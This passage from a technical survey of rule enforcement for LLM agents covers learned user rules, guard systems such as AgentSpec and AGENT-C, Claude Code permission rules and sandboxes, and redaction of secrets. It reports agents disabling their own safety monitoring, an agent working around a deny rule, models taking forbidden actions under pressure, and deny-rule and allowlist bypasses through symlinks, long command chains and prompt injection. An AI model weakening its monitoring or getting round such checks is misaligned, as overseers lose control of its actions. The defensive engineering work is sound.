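Users also state rules in passing when they correct an agent. TellOnce, the system behind the diagnostic described earlier, turns these corrections into stored rules. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user tells a coding agent that, in this project, it should keep comments explaining why a workaround is needed.

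A model first reads the user's message alone and checks whether it might contain a lasting correction. It flags doubtful cases, since later steps can still reject them. If it flags nothing, the rules stay as they are. Otherwise the system reads the recent conversation to find what the user was referring to. It may use the conversation to clarify the user's words but not to add requirements, and it must support each proposed rule with exact quotations from the user.

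Next the system determines the rule's scope. "In this project" means that the rule about comments lasts beyond the current task but applies only to that project. The system does not store an instruction to add no dependencies "for this refactor only", because it ends with the task. If the scope remains unclear, the system does not create a rule. In a test on 192 instructions, the system rejected all 48 temporary ones, held back all 24 whose trigger was unclear, and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. The result depends on the model, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the system held back only 18 of the 24 unclear ones.

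The system then compares the correction with the rules it already has. It may reuse, revise or replace a rule, or add a new one. Exceptions stay attached to the rules they modify, and the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. For example, if a user who prefers short answers asks for detail "this time", the request is an exception, but asking for detail "from now on" changes the rule. On 16 real corrections, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also picked the right existing rule. Most of its mistakes involved several rules with related meanings.

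A finished rule gets one of four treatments:

- **Programmatic check.** Ordinary code tests the rule. This is possible only for rules that apply everywhere, without conditions or exceptions, and the current version supports three kinds: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, and a field that must have a given value.
- **Model-based check.** A model judges the evidence against written criteria. The rule about comments belongs here, because a reworded comment can still give the same reason.
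- **Guidance only.** The rule is clear, but the system could not produce a reliable check. The agent receives the rule as text.
- **Inactive.** The meaning is ambiguous, so the system neither shows the rule to the agent nor checks it.

Before a check is used, the system generates three to nine examples that include compliance, violations and cases outside the rule's scope. For the rule about comments, an edit that keeps the workaround but deletes its explanation should fail, and one that rewords the explanation should pass. A second model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels and judges whether the check still matches what the user meant. The system then runs the check on every example. If there is any disagreement, the system sends the proposal back for revision, up to three rounds. If disagreement remains after that, the rule becomes guidance or stays inactive.

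The checks gave the expected answer in 173 of 176 such examples. But the examples and the checks came from the same process, so the examples are more likely to reveal a badly built check than a situation that neither model thought of.

### Results on ClawArena and MemoryArena

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the whole procedure with three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences. The agents first worked through learning tasks and received corrections. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and tested the agents, without further feedback, on 474 new questions from ClawArena and 415 new travel-planning questions from MemoryArena. An answer counted as a violation if it broke any preference that applied.

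The table gives the average percentage of answers with a violation. PGMem is a memory system, like Mem0. The "text only" column gives the results for agents that received all of TellOnce's learned rules in the prompt, with no selection and no checks.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce rules, text only | TellOnce in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
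| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six settings, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's. A fifth system, Zoro, had little effect on violations.

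Much of TellOnce's lead over the memory systems came from putting well-formed rules in the prompt, before any check ran. For Luna, these rules account for about half of the 39-point gap between PGMem and TellOnce on ClawArena, and for most of the gap on MemoryArena. Working out what the user meant and where it applies therefore helps even without checks. For Haiku on ClawArena, however, the rule text barely helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from selecting and checking rules. For Sol on MemoryArena, TellOnce's 3-point lead over PGMem is too small to mean much, because TellOnce's results there varied between users with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

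The evaluation may overstate TellOnce's performance. One model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran the model-based checks and scored the final answers. The scorer was not shown which method had produced an answer, but if it misread a preference in the same way as the checker, TellOnce would get credit for the shared mistake. Answers that the scorer could not judge counted as free of violations for every method. The simulated users agreed well with five real researchers about when to complain, but their complaints matched the researcher's actual preference in only two thirds of cases.

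### When rules conflict

Once a store holds more than a few rules, two of them may give different answers about the same action. LeanGuard avoids the problem by sorting rules into three kinds. A permit places an action in an allowed class, a requirement adds an obligation, and a forbid rules the action out. For an action with applicable permits *p*, requirements *r* and forbids *f*, the decision is

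allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ … ∨ *p*ₖ) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ … ∧ *r*ₘ) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ … ∨ *f*ₙ) ∧ no errors

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". At least one permit must hold, every requirement must hold, and no forbid may hold. In the online shop, a permit might let the agent post to the staff chat, and a forbid might exclude posts with the database password. A post with the password satisfies both, and the formula gives "deny". The order of the rules in the file makes no difference, and a broad permit added later can't override the forbid.

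Fathom, another rule system, gets a similar result through the order in which rules run. The last rule to run determines the decision, and by convention rules that deny run after rules that allow. This works as long as every author gives a new rule the right priority.

A solver can find some conflicts between rules before any agent runs. Datla and colleagues translate rules into logical constraints and look for pairs where one rule requires what the other forbids and both can apply in the same circumstances. People then decide which rule should take precedence.

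TellOnce ranks the user's current instructions above the rules it has learned. This is sensible for preferences, which belong to the user. But the same ranking would let any shop customer cancel the rule about the password, so an operator's rules must rank above a user's instructions.

When no rule mentions an action, the first bracket of the formula is false because there is no permit, so LeanGuard denies the action. Edictum allows it unless the operator adds a catch-all rule. Denying by default can block legitimate work. In a set of attack tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely changed anything, the completion rate stayed at about 75%. The drop came from missing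 permits, which an operator can add, but each new permit also allows an action that an attacker could exploit.

### When evidence is missing or the check fails

A check may lack the information it needs. Checking TellOnce's rule about workarounds requires both the old comment and the new one, so no verdict is possible if nobody recorded the old file. TellOnce therefore has an "unknown" result, separate from "satisfied", "violated" and "not applicable", and never treats it as compliance. An unknown result also cannot clear an earlier violation if the work has not changed.

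An unknown result produces a reminder before the final reply and only a log note at the final reply, so it doesn't stop the agent. That is a fair compromise for a preference about comments, but the operator would want an unknown result to block the agent when the rule concerns a password.

Some rule languages don't distinguish missing data from empty data. Superagent's *Rule language* replaces missing text with an empty string and a missing list with an empty list. A rule that checks missing text for a password therefore gives the same result as it would for text that contains no password. Negative conditions are especially prone to this error. If a rule allows a payment when the recipient is *not* on a list of blocked accounts, and the list fails to load, a program that treats the missing list as empty will approve every recipient. LeanGuard protects against this with the "no errors" term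 in its formula, which denies the action if any relevant part of the evaluation fails.

A check can also break, and the software then either blocks the action ("fails closed") or lets it through ("fails open"). Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety*, a set of guidelines for developers, recommends denying the action whenever a check produces an error or an ambiguous result. Edictum does this for faulty rules, values of the wrong type and missing fields. If one of Anthropic's hooks crashes, the normal permission process applies.

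A checker that fails closed blocks a call when the checker itself has a fault, so its faults cause lost work. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped (about 4%) had run into a fault in the component that gathers the evidence. That rate is low enough to accept for payments but annoying for routine reads.

A checker can also fail without producing any error. Edictum once offered a Python add-on for Claude Code whose verdicts used a value that Claude Code rejects. The rules were sound and the evaluation worked, but the add-on did not block any tools, and the developers removed it. Unit tests of the rules would not have revealed this. An operator needs to attempt a harmless forbidden call through the complete system and confirm that the tool does not run.

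### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Software can also edit a rule that is stored as data. A coding agent often has permission to change files, and if the rules are among those files, the agent can remove an obstacle by editing them. It can do this without intending harm. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. If only a line in the prompt forbids changes to the rule file, every code-checked rule in the file depends on a prompt-only rule.

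The agent must not be able to change the stored rules. An operator can keep them on a separate server or under a separate user account, where the agent's tools can't write. The program that evaluates the rules, the settings that switch it on and the evidence it relies on need the same protection. In LeanGuard, the agent never writes rules, proofs or records of approval. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so an injected note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the decision.

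TellOnce limits how learned rules enter the store. A background process, separate from the working agent, updates the store based on the user's words. The agent may appeal once against a verdict on its work, but a successful appeal applies only to that piece of work and leaves the rule unchanged. Because models carry out most of these steps, the separation is weaker than a file permission.

Digital signatures help detect changes made elsewhere. The person who approves a set of rules signs it with a private key, and the harness refuses any set whose signature does not match. Edictum offers this as an optional feature. PolicyLLM protects its log of decisions in a related way, by linking each entry to the one before, so a later alteration breaks the chain.

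*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) examines an attack on the tool descriptions that a check uses to decide which tools to offer an agent. If an attacker forges a description, the check makes the wrong decision before the agent has done anything. Signatures alone are not enough, because an honest developer can sign an incorrect description. The paper's defence requires signatures, checks the form of each description, and compares a tool's actual effects with the stated ones while it runs. With all three measures, the rate of successful injection attacks in the paper's tests returned to zero, and the system did not reject too many legitimate descriptions.

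## Rules scoped by tool call

Tool calls are the easiest part of an agent's behavior to govern, because the harness receives each one as a function name with labelled arguments before running it. The harness looks up the rules for that function, tests their conditions, and then either runs the function or refuses.

How well a rule scoped by tool call works depends on how much of the action the check can take into account. The check can read a file path or a payment amount from the call's arguments, but it needs a record of earlier calls to tell whether a customer has logged in, and access to a database to find who owns an order. A shell command can start other programs, so its effect may not be determined until it runs.

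### Single calls in AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules about an agent's actions. Its implementation intercepts the function that runs the agent's loop in LangChain, a widely used agent framework. Rules can take effect before an action runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent is about to finish.

Their example is an agent with access to a bank account, whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, so the transfer should go through without fuss. But the user may later have a colleague called Bob. The rule for this case is five lines long:

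```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The second is the trigger, so the harness checks this rule only when the agent proposes a transfer. The third is the predicate, a test that is either true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so the test is true if the recipient is outside the family. The fourth line is the enforcement, which pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm, and the last line closes the rule. A transfer to the son therefore goes straight through, while a transfer to the colleague waits for the user.

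Formally, a rule is a triple (*η*, *P*, *E*) of a triggering event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcements. The agent violates the rule if *η* occurs and every predicate in *P* is true of the user's request and the run so far, so each added predicate narrows the rule. Besides asking the user, an enforcement can stop the agent, run a different action that the rule specifies, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan again.

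The rule is easy to read, but most of its meaning depends on `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that somebody has to write. With the same five-line rule, that function could check the recipient's account number against a stored list, or it could compare only first names and accept a stranger who shares a relative's name.

### What AgentSpec's rules caught

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, they used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky requests in 25 categories, from posting sensitive files online to writing a faulty search pattern. They wrote one rule per category. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts.

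The rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts, or 79%, although the paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The figures agree if one leaves out two categories, with 58 attempts in total, in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked to produce. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining 364 attempts. Most of the misses among these were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers inspected every flagged program and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary. Nobody in this test was trying to get past the rules, so the results only show how well the rules recognise the dangers they were written for.

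The second agent controlled a robotic arm and was tested on 250 hazardous tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Without rules, its completion rate was highest for breaking and dropping things, at 79%. With 12 rules, it completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which covered 96 of the hazardous tasks, stops the arm from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

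The third was Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. With rules, it passed all eight in every run. These rules change driving settings and don't block anything. For example, one sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The "100% compliance" result is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only eight scenarios and the rules came from an earlier project that had developed them to repair the same violations.

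The checks add very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robotic arm, whose runs averaged 9.8 seconds. The main delay comes from enforcement, because when a rule requires the user's input, the agent has to wait for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Some of the misses occurred because o1 copied the examples too closely. Its rules about deleting important configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples. For the robotic arm, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but elsewhere describes the first figure as the share of risky cases stopped, which is what recall normally means. If the recall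 figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. They also banned all pouring, so the houseplants were not watered. For the vehicles, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop abruptly at any obstacle within five metres.

Someone who knew the domain could have spotted most of these mistakes by reading the rule and its predicate. So model-written rules, like the policy translations described earlier, are useful as drafts, but a domain expert needs to review them.

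### Rules about the order of calls

Many policies concern the order of actions. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before looking up their orders. Checking the arguments of a single call can't establish that the agent followed this order.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system for such rules. One of its cases comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second model plays the customer. A customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The agent fetches the order and discloses the details without first verifying the customer's identity, even though it is supervised by DynaGuard, a model that judges another model's output against a written policy.

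AGENT-C's rule for this case requires that an earlier call looked up the customer by email, and it adds three conditions. The lookup must have succeeded, the customer it found must be the owner of this order, and the order must exist. The second condition matters most, because without it a customer could identify themselves truthfully and then read a stranger's order. Leaving out the other two conditions, the rule has the form

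∀*t*: tool(*t*) = read order ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: tool(*t*′) = find customer ∧ output(*t*′) = owner(order)

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". For every step *t* at which the agent reads an order, there is an earlier step *t*′ at which it found the customer who owns that order.

To apply the rule, AGENT-C keeps a trace, which is a list of every call so far with its inputs, its output and the relevant facts from the shop's records. Suppose the agent first proposes to read the order. AGENT-C looks up the order's owner, provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace, and passes the trace and the rule to a solver, which checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule. None can, because the customer lookup has to come before the order is read, so the call doesn't run. The agent then looks up the customer by email and gets a customer number. When it again proposes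 to read the order, the trace contains an earlier step whose output matches the owner, so the call runs.

When AGENT-C refuses a call, the model has to produce something else. If AGENT-C has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, as with open models, it discards the offending part of the call and generates it again. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the first method used 40% fewer output tokens than the second and raised task completion from 36.5% to 42.1%.

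AGENT-C also has rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". These are weaker because a check can refuse a forbidden call but can't make the model propose a required one. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, AGENT-C can only record that the run ended in error.

The table gives the results for retail tasks, in percent. The ordinary tasks are the 115 in τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 17 hostile tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

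| Model | Guard | Rules kept, ordinary tasks | Completed within the rules, ordinary tasks | Harm done, hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AGENT-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |
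| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 |

The row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard is the most informative. The model, a leading one in 2025, had the policy in its prompt and followed the rules in 93% of ordinary tasks. But when the customer pressured it, it took the forbidden action in 5 of 17 tasks, a weakness that an operator would have missed by testing only with polite customers.

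The 100% figures follow from the design, like the zeros of the tool-filtering proxy discussed earlier, because no call runs unless the solver accepts it. The study counts a task as completed only if the agent also kept the rules, so preventing violations can raise the completion rate. Sonnet broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail tasks, and turning about half of those into compliant successes would account for its whole gain of 4 points. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that the guard made the agent better at the rest of its work. On the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, Sonnet gained 1.5 points and GPT-5 gained 4.8, while Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with AGENT-C (35.8%).

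The comparison with AgentSpec is also less direct than it looks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. AgentSpec's predicates receive the run so far, so a programmer could write a check of the order of calls by hand, but the language has no built-in support for this.

AGENT-C's guarantee covers the rule as written. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The second half of the printed rule checks only whether the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card", so something else has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the shop's records while AGENT-C is using them, which may not be true in a busy shop with several agents.

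AGENT-C slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under AGENT-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a guard. Developers may not need to write the rules by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into AGENT-C's language, and its version gave Qwen3-8B the same 100% compliance and 42.1% completion as the hand-written one, though it included some unnecessary checks. That is a better result than o1's with AgentSpec, but it comes from one policy that was already written as explicit rules.

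### Denylists, allowlists and a guard in use

In AgentSpec, the rule about pouring uses an allowlist, which forbids everything it doesn't name, so it protects a laptop and any other object its author never thought of. The rules that o1 wrote about configuration files amounted to a denylist, so they missed every file they didn't name.

Denylists and allowlists will both be incomplete. A gap in a denylist lets a violation through, usually without anyone noticing, while a gap in an allowlist blocks legitimate work and somebody complains. For a rule that protects a secret, blocking legitimate work is much better than missing a violation, but an allowlist is practical only where people can say in advance what the agent will need.

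A guard published with a benchmark shows how this works in a real rule set. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether memory systems help coding agents with later tasks. The tasks come from public software projects, and their solutions are online. With open access to the web, the agent often looked up the solutions, and it solved 93.3% of 344 tasks without any memory. The researchers therefore had to keep the agent from finding the solutions while still letting it work.

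They wrote the restrictions into the prompt and enforced them in two further layers. The first removes four tools, two that search or fetch web pages and two that move the agent to another copy of the project. The second, a hook, inspects every request to the remaining tools. The table lists the hook's main rules.

| Area | Blocked | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Git, which keeps a project's history | Everything except two commands | Viewing the current state of the files and the changes to them |
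| Web addresses in commands | Named code-hosting sites, question-and-answer sites, search engines and the benchmark's own site | Connections that the task needs |
| Installing software | Packages from a web address or a code repository | Ordinary packages by name |
| Files | Hidden tests and solutions, project history, other copies of the project | The project's own files and tests |
| The guard | Attempts to switch it off or get round it | Requests that pass the other checks |

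The rule for Git is an allowlist and the rule for web addresses is a denylist, probably because an agent fixing a bug needs very little from Git, whereas nobody can list every server that a project's tests or packages might use. The denylist covers only the sites on it, and only where the guard detects an address in the text of a command. Chen and colleagues therefore call the arrangement a closed-book environment, not a fully offline sandbox.

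Under these restrictions the share of solved tasks fell to 73.2%. Chen and colleagues think this lower figure is closer to the agent's real ability. That seems right, but the prompt also forbade documentation and tutorials, so part of the 20-point drop may come from losing ordinary help. They applied the prompt and the guard together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt would have achieved alone.

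### Permission rules in a coding agent

Chen and colleagues' guard ran inside Claude Code, which also has its own permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, each rule consists of a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern for its main argument, and belongs to one of three lists. "Deny" rules block a call, "ask" rules ask the user to approve it, and "allow" rules let it run without asking. Claude Code checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule, so an operator who wants an exception usually has to narrow the deny rule.

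A denial that names only a tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a denial with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Under the earlier grading, the first is close to capability-bound and the second is code-checked.

In doubtful cases, the software restricts the call. If a shell command joins several commands, a deny rule applies when any of them matches, but the whole command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies. Deny and ask rules can also test a single parameter of a call, but allow rules can't, because one harmless parameter doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

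Hooks run before the rules are checked, but according to Anthropic, a hook that approves a call doesn't bypass the deny and ask rules. However, on a machine without an organisation's managed settings or login, a user-installed "mod", a type of extension, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

The most common failure is probably a rule that protects the wrong thing. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project with one repository for the software and another for the teaching material. A misplaced dot in a deny rule's path made the rule protect the wrong repository. The agent worked around the rule, reported this more than once, and apologised.

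Such mistakes are easy to make because paths in these rules have their own syntax. A single slash at the start of a path normally means the top of the file system, but here it means a folder that depends on where the rule is stored. The same rule denying access to a "secrets" folder can protect the project's secrets if it is in the project's settings, but an unrelated folder if it is in the user's personal settings. Claude Code also accepts path rules for its file-writing tool but never applies them, because it checks the paths of all edits against the rules for a different tool name. A trial call like the one described earlier would reveal this.

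### Why shell commands resist patterns

Most tools have arguments with a fixed meaning, whereas the shell tool takes one string that is itself a program. The operator's rule is nearly always about what that program does, but a pattern can only check its text.

Different shell commands can have the same effect, because the same program can run under different names, with its options in a different order, or from inside another command. Claude Code accounts for some of these variations before it compares a command with its rules. It splits joined commands into parts, strips certain wrappers that only start another program, and checks the files that a command reads from or writes to through redirection. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user before running it. Even so, Anthropic says that a rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary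 around the program". It calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments, such as the web address it may contact, "fragile".

The other difficulty is that one permitted program can do many things. Some programs run other programs, so a rule that allows one of them by name also allows whatever it starts. A language interpreter is the extreme case, as in the CodeScribe incident. Rules about files have the same gap: a rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself.

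Denylists suffer mainly from the first difficulty and allowlists from the second, so switching from one to the other doesn't solve the problem.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that the coding agent Claude Code did not strictly enforce its deny rules for files reached through symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another file. The rule did not match because it listed the file's path and the agent requested the link's path. The entry rates the flaw as high severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7.

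SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports a second flaw, which the security firm Adversa found in how Claude Code handled long chains of commands. Claude Code analysed only a limited number of joined commands, and beyond that limit it asked the user for permission even if a deny rule covered one of them. Asking is better than silently approving, but people write deny rules to block actions without relying on a user to read a permission request carefully, and they didn't know that Claude Code would ask instead of blocking. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic has since shipped a fix.

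Allowlists have failed too. NIST's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. By default, Cursor asked for approval of every command, but users could instead choose an allowlist of commands to run automatically. Until version 1.3 fixed the flaw, an attacker could use indirect prompt injection to run commands outside that list without approval.

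In all three cases the rule was sound, but the software misjudged what it applied to. Each fix closed one gap in how the software matches text to the thing it refers to, and other gaps probably remain.

### Checking the object and confining the process

One remedy is to compare the rule with the object that a name refers to. Claude Code now checks both the path the model requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. Until version 2.1.268, long after the fix for symbolic links, a deny rule written with a linked folder's path still did not cover the same folder under its real path.

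AGENT-C applies the same idea to orders. It looks up an order's owner to decide whether the customer may see it, rather than judging from the order number. This works wherever there is an authoritative record of what a name refers to, such as a file system or a database. Shell commands have no such record, since the only complete way to find out what a program does is to run it.

The alternative is to let the command run in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to files and network addresses outside a set boundary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks permission rules against a command's text before it runs, while the operating system applies the sandbox to the running process and everything that process starts. The sandbox's limits therefore apply however the model wrote the command, and even if a program that looked harmless does something unexpected once it is running.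 The sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic notes that without network limits, a compromised agent could send sensitive files away, and that without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and commands can run outside it even when an operator has turned it on. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the system is unsupported, commands run without it unless the operator has set Claude Code to exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves this retry, so a rule written to reduce permission prompts can let the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

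The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and local servers that supply extra tools. In the online shop, even if a sandbox stopped every shell command from reading the configuration file with the password, the file-reading tool could still open it. The operator needs either a deny rule for that tool or a container around the whole agent, which puts the tools, hooks and servers behind the same boundary as the shell commands.

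Organisations also have to consider who can loosen each control. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, users can't override a denial set by an administrator, but they can widen the sandbox's read access because the sandbox combines rules from several sources. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents this.

Anthropic says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The sandbox's network filter allows or blocks traffic based on the site name a program requests, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the operator permits a large code-hosting site, the agent can download what it needs from that site and may also be able to send data to it.

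A sandbox also can't replace rules about what an action means to the business. The operating system controls access to files, processes and network connections, but it doesn't track refunds or whether a customer has logged in. If it permits connections to the shop's database, it won't block a refund to the wrong account made over one of them.

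## Rules scoped by field key and by term

A sandbox can block an agent's access to a whole file, but agents often have to read data in which only one part is secret. A rule for such data has to identify that part by its field key or its text.

A field-key rule protects whatever value sits under a named slot. Suppose that in the online shop a tool returns this record:

```
{"host": "db.shop.example", "user": "reports", "password": "BlueTeapot42"}
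```

Under the rule "remove the value under `password`", the harness passes on the host and the user name but blanks out the password. It doesn't need a stored copy of the password to do this, so the rule keeps working after the operator sets a new one. But the rule only works on data that the harness can split into keys and values.

A term rule matches a word, string or pattern in text. The text needs no structure, so the rule works on a chat post or an error message, but someone has to choose the terms beforehand. Edictum's rule about sensitive files combines the two scopes by matching terms in the value under one field key.

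OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor*, which cleans the records that programs keep of their own activity, also combines the two kinds of rule. It deletes every attribute whose key is not on an allowlist, then masks any remaining value that matches a blocked pattern. If the operator leaves the allowlist empty, the processor removes every attribute, so forgetting to set it deletes data instead of exposing it.

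### Where the label gets lost

A field-key rule stops working once a program copies the value into prose. An error message that reads "login failed for reports with BlueTeapot42" has no `password` field to check. Agents make such copies all the time, because writing a reply means turning records into sentences.

Ordinary programs do the same in their logs, which agents then read as tool output. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 101 reports of security problems in logging code from 63 open-source projects. Apache Hive, a data-warehouse program, included raw arguments and rows of data in its error messages. Apache Samza printed its entire configuration, including passwords, as one piece of text.

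A label can also be present but wrong. Apache Kafka, a messaging system, masked passwords in its configuration, but its warning about unrecognised settings printed their values unmasked, so an operator who misspelled the name of a password setting got the password in the log. *Defects4Log* (2025) describes another case, from Hive, where a variable called `confVal` could hold a database address containing a password. A rule that protects keys called "password" would miss both. An allowlist of keys would remove Kafka's misspelled setting, but it can't remove a secret inside a value that the operator has chosen to keep.

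Of the 101 problems, 43 concerned masking. The developers had not masked the data at all in 36 of those, and the mask was faulty in the other 7. Yuan and colleagues kept only reports with a known solution, so the counts don't measure how common each fault is in general, but they suggest that developers forget to apply a mask more often than they write a bad one.

Some text keeps its labels, but not in the form a rule is written to match. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) describe a credential they found while auditing agents' session logs. A debugging command had printed a list of running programs, and one of the command lines contained the credential inside a shell expression. The variable's name was beside it, but a rule that matches simple "key = value" pairs would have missed the credential.

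Field-key rules can block harmless data too. A rule that hides every key containing "token" also hides `max_tokens`, a common setting that limits the length of a model's reply.

When a value appears in prose without its field key, a harness that stored the value earlier can still find it with a term search. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) gives such a rule for an agent that answers questions about patients. The harness stores each record that the agent reads. Before sending a reply, the harness searches it for every value stored under the key `ssn`, which holds US Social Security numbers. It blocks the reply if it finds a number belonging to anyone except the patient in the user's request. The field key identifies which values to search for, so nobody has to list the numbers in advance.

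### Four things a term rule can look for

A term rule can look for four different things, which people often group together as "keyword filters". The examples in the table use the shop's password and some invented text.

| Target | What it catches | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A topic word, such as "password" | "The password is BlueTeapot42" | "The password page is down" |
| The registered secret, here `BlueTeapot42` | Any text that contains it, whatever the topic | Very little, unless the secret is also an ordinary word |
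| The typical shape of a kind of secret | Keys nobody has registered, if their format is distinctive | Order numbers and identifiers with the same shape |
| A file name, such as `.env` | Requests for files with that name | Harmless files with a similar name |

A topic word shows what a text is about, but it is only a weak sign of whether the text discloses anything. "Log in with BlueTeapot42" gives away a password without using the word "password". Topic words are better suited to rules about subjects, such as "don't discuss salaries", although people can also discuss a subject without naming it.

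Searching for the registered secret itself is much more precise. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects, redacts its logs this way. According to GitHub, it looks for exact matches of each configured secret and for common encodings of it, but GitHub doesn't guarantee that every secret will be redacted, because a program can transform a value in many ways. GitHub also advises against registering a block of structured data as a single secret. If the shop registered its whole configuration file, a log that printed only the password line would not match, and the password would stay visible.

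This method requires the checker to hold a copy of every secret, and somebody has to update the list whenever a secret changes. It also can't protect a secret that the operator doesn't know about, such as a password that a customer types into a chat.

Rules that match a value's format fill part of that gap. Many providers issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so software can recognise a key it has never seen, but a password chosen by a person has no such format. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents' runs, lists passwords, database connection strings and most personal data among the things its pattern rules are known to miss.

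File names are useful to check before an agent opens a file, because its contents are not yet available. The name itself can also be sensitive, as in Xia and Park's example, `layoff_bob.pdf`. On 30 test examples, their rules raised no false alarms but found only 40% of the sensitive names. The rules and a small language model together found all of them, though the reported scores imply that about one flag in six was wrong. The model took about three quarters of a second per check, whereas the rules clean a whole agent turn in about 14 microseconds.

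### From exact matches to randomness

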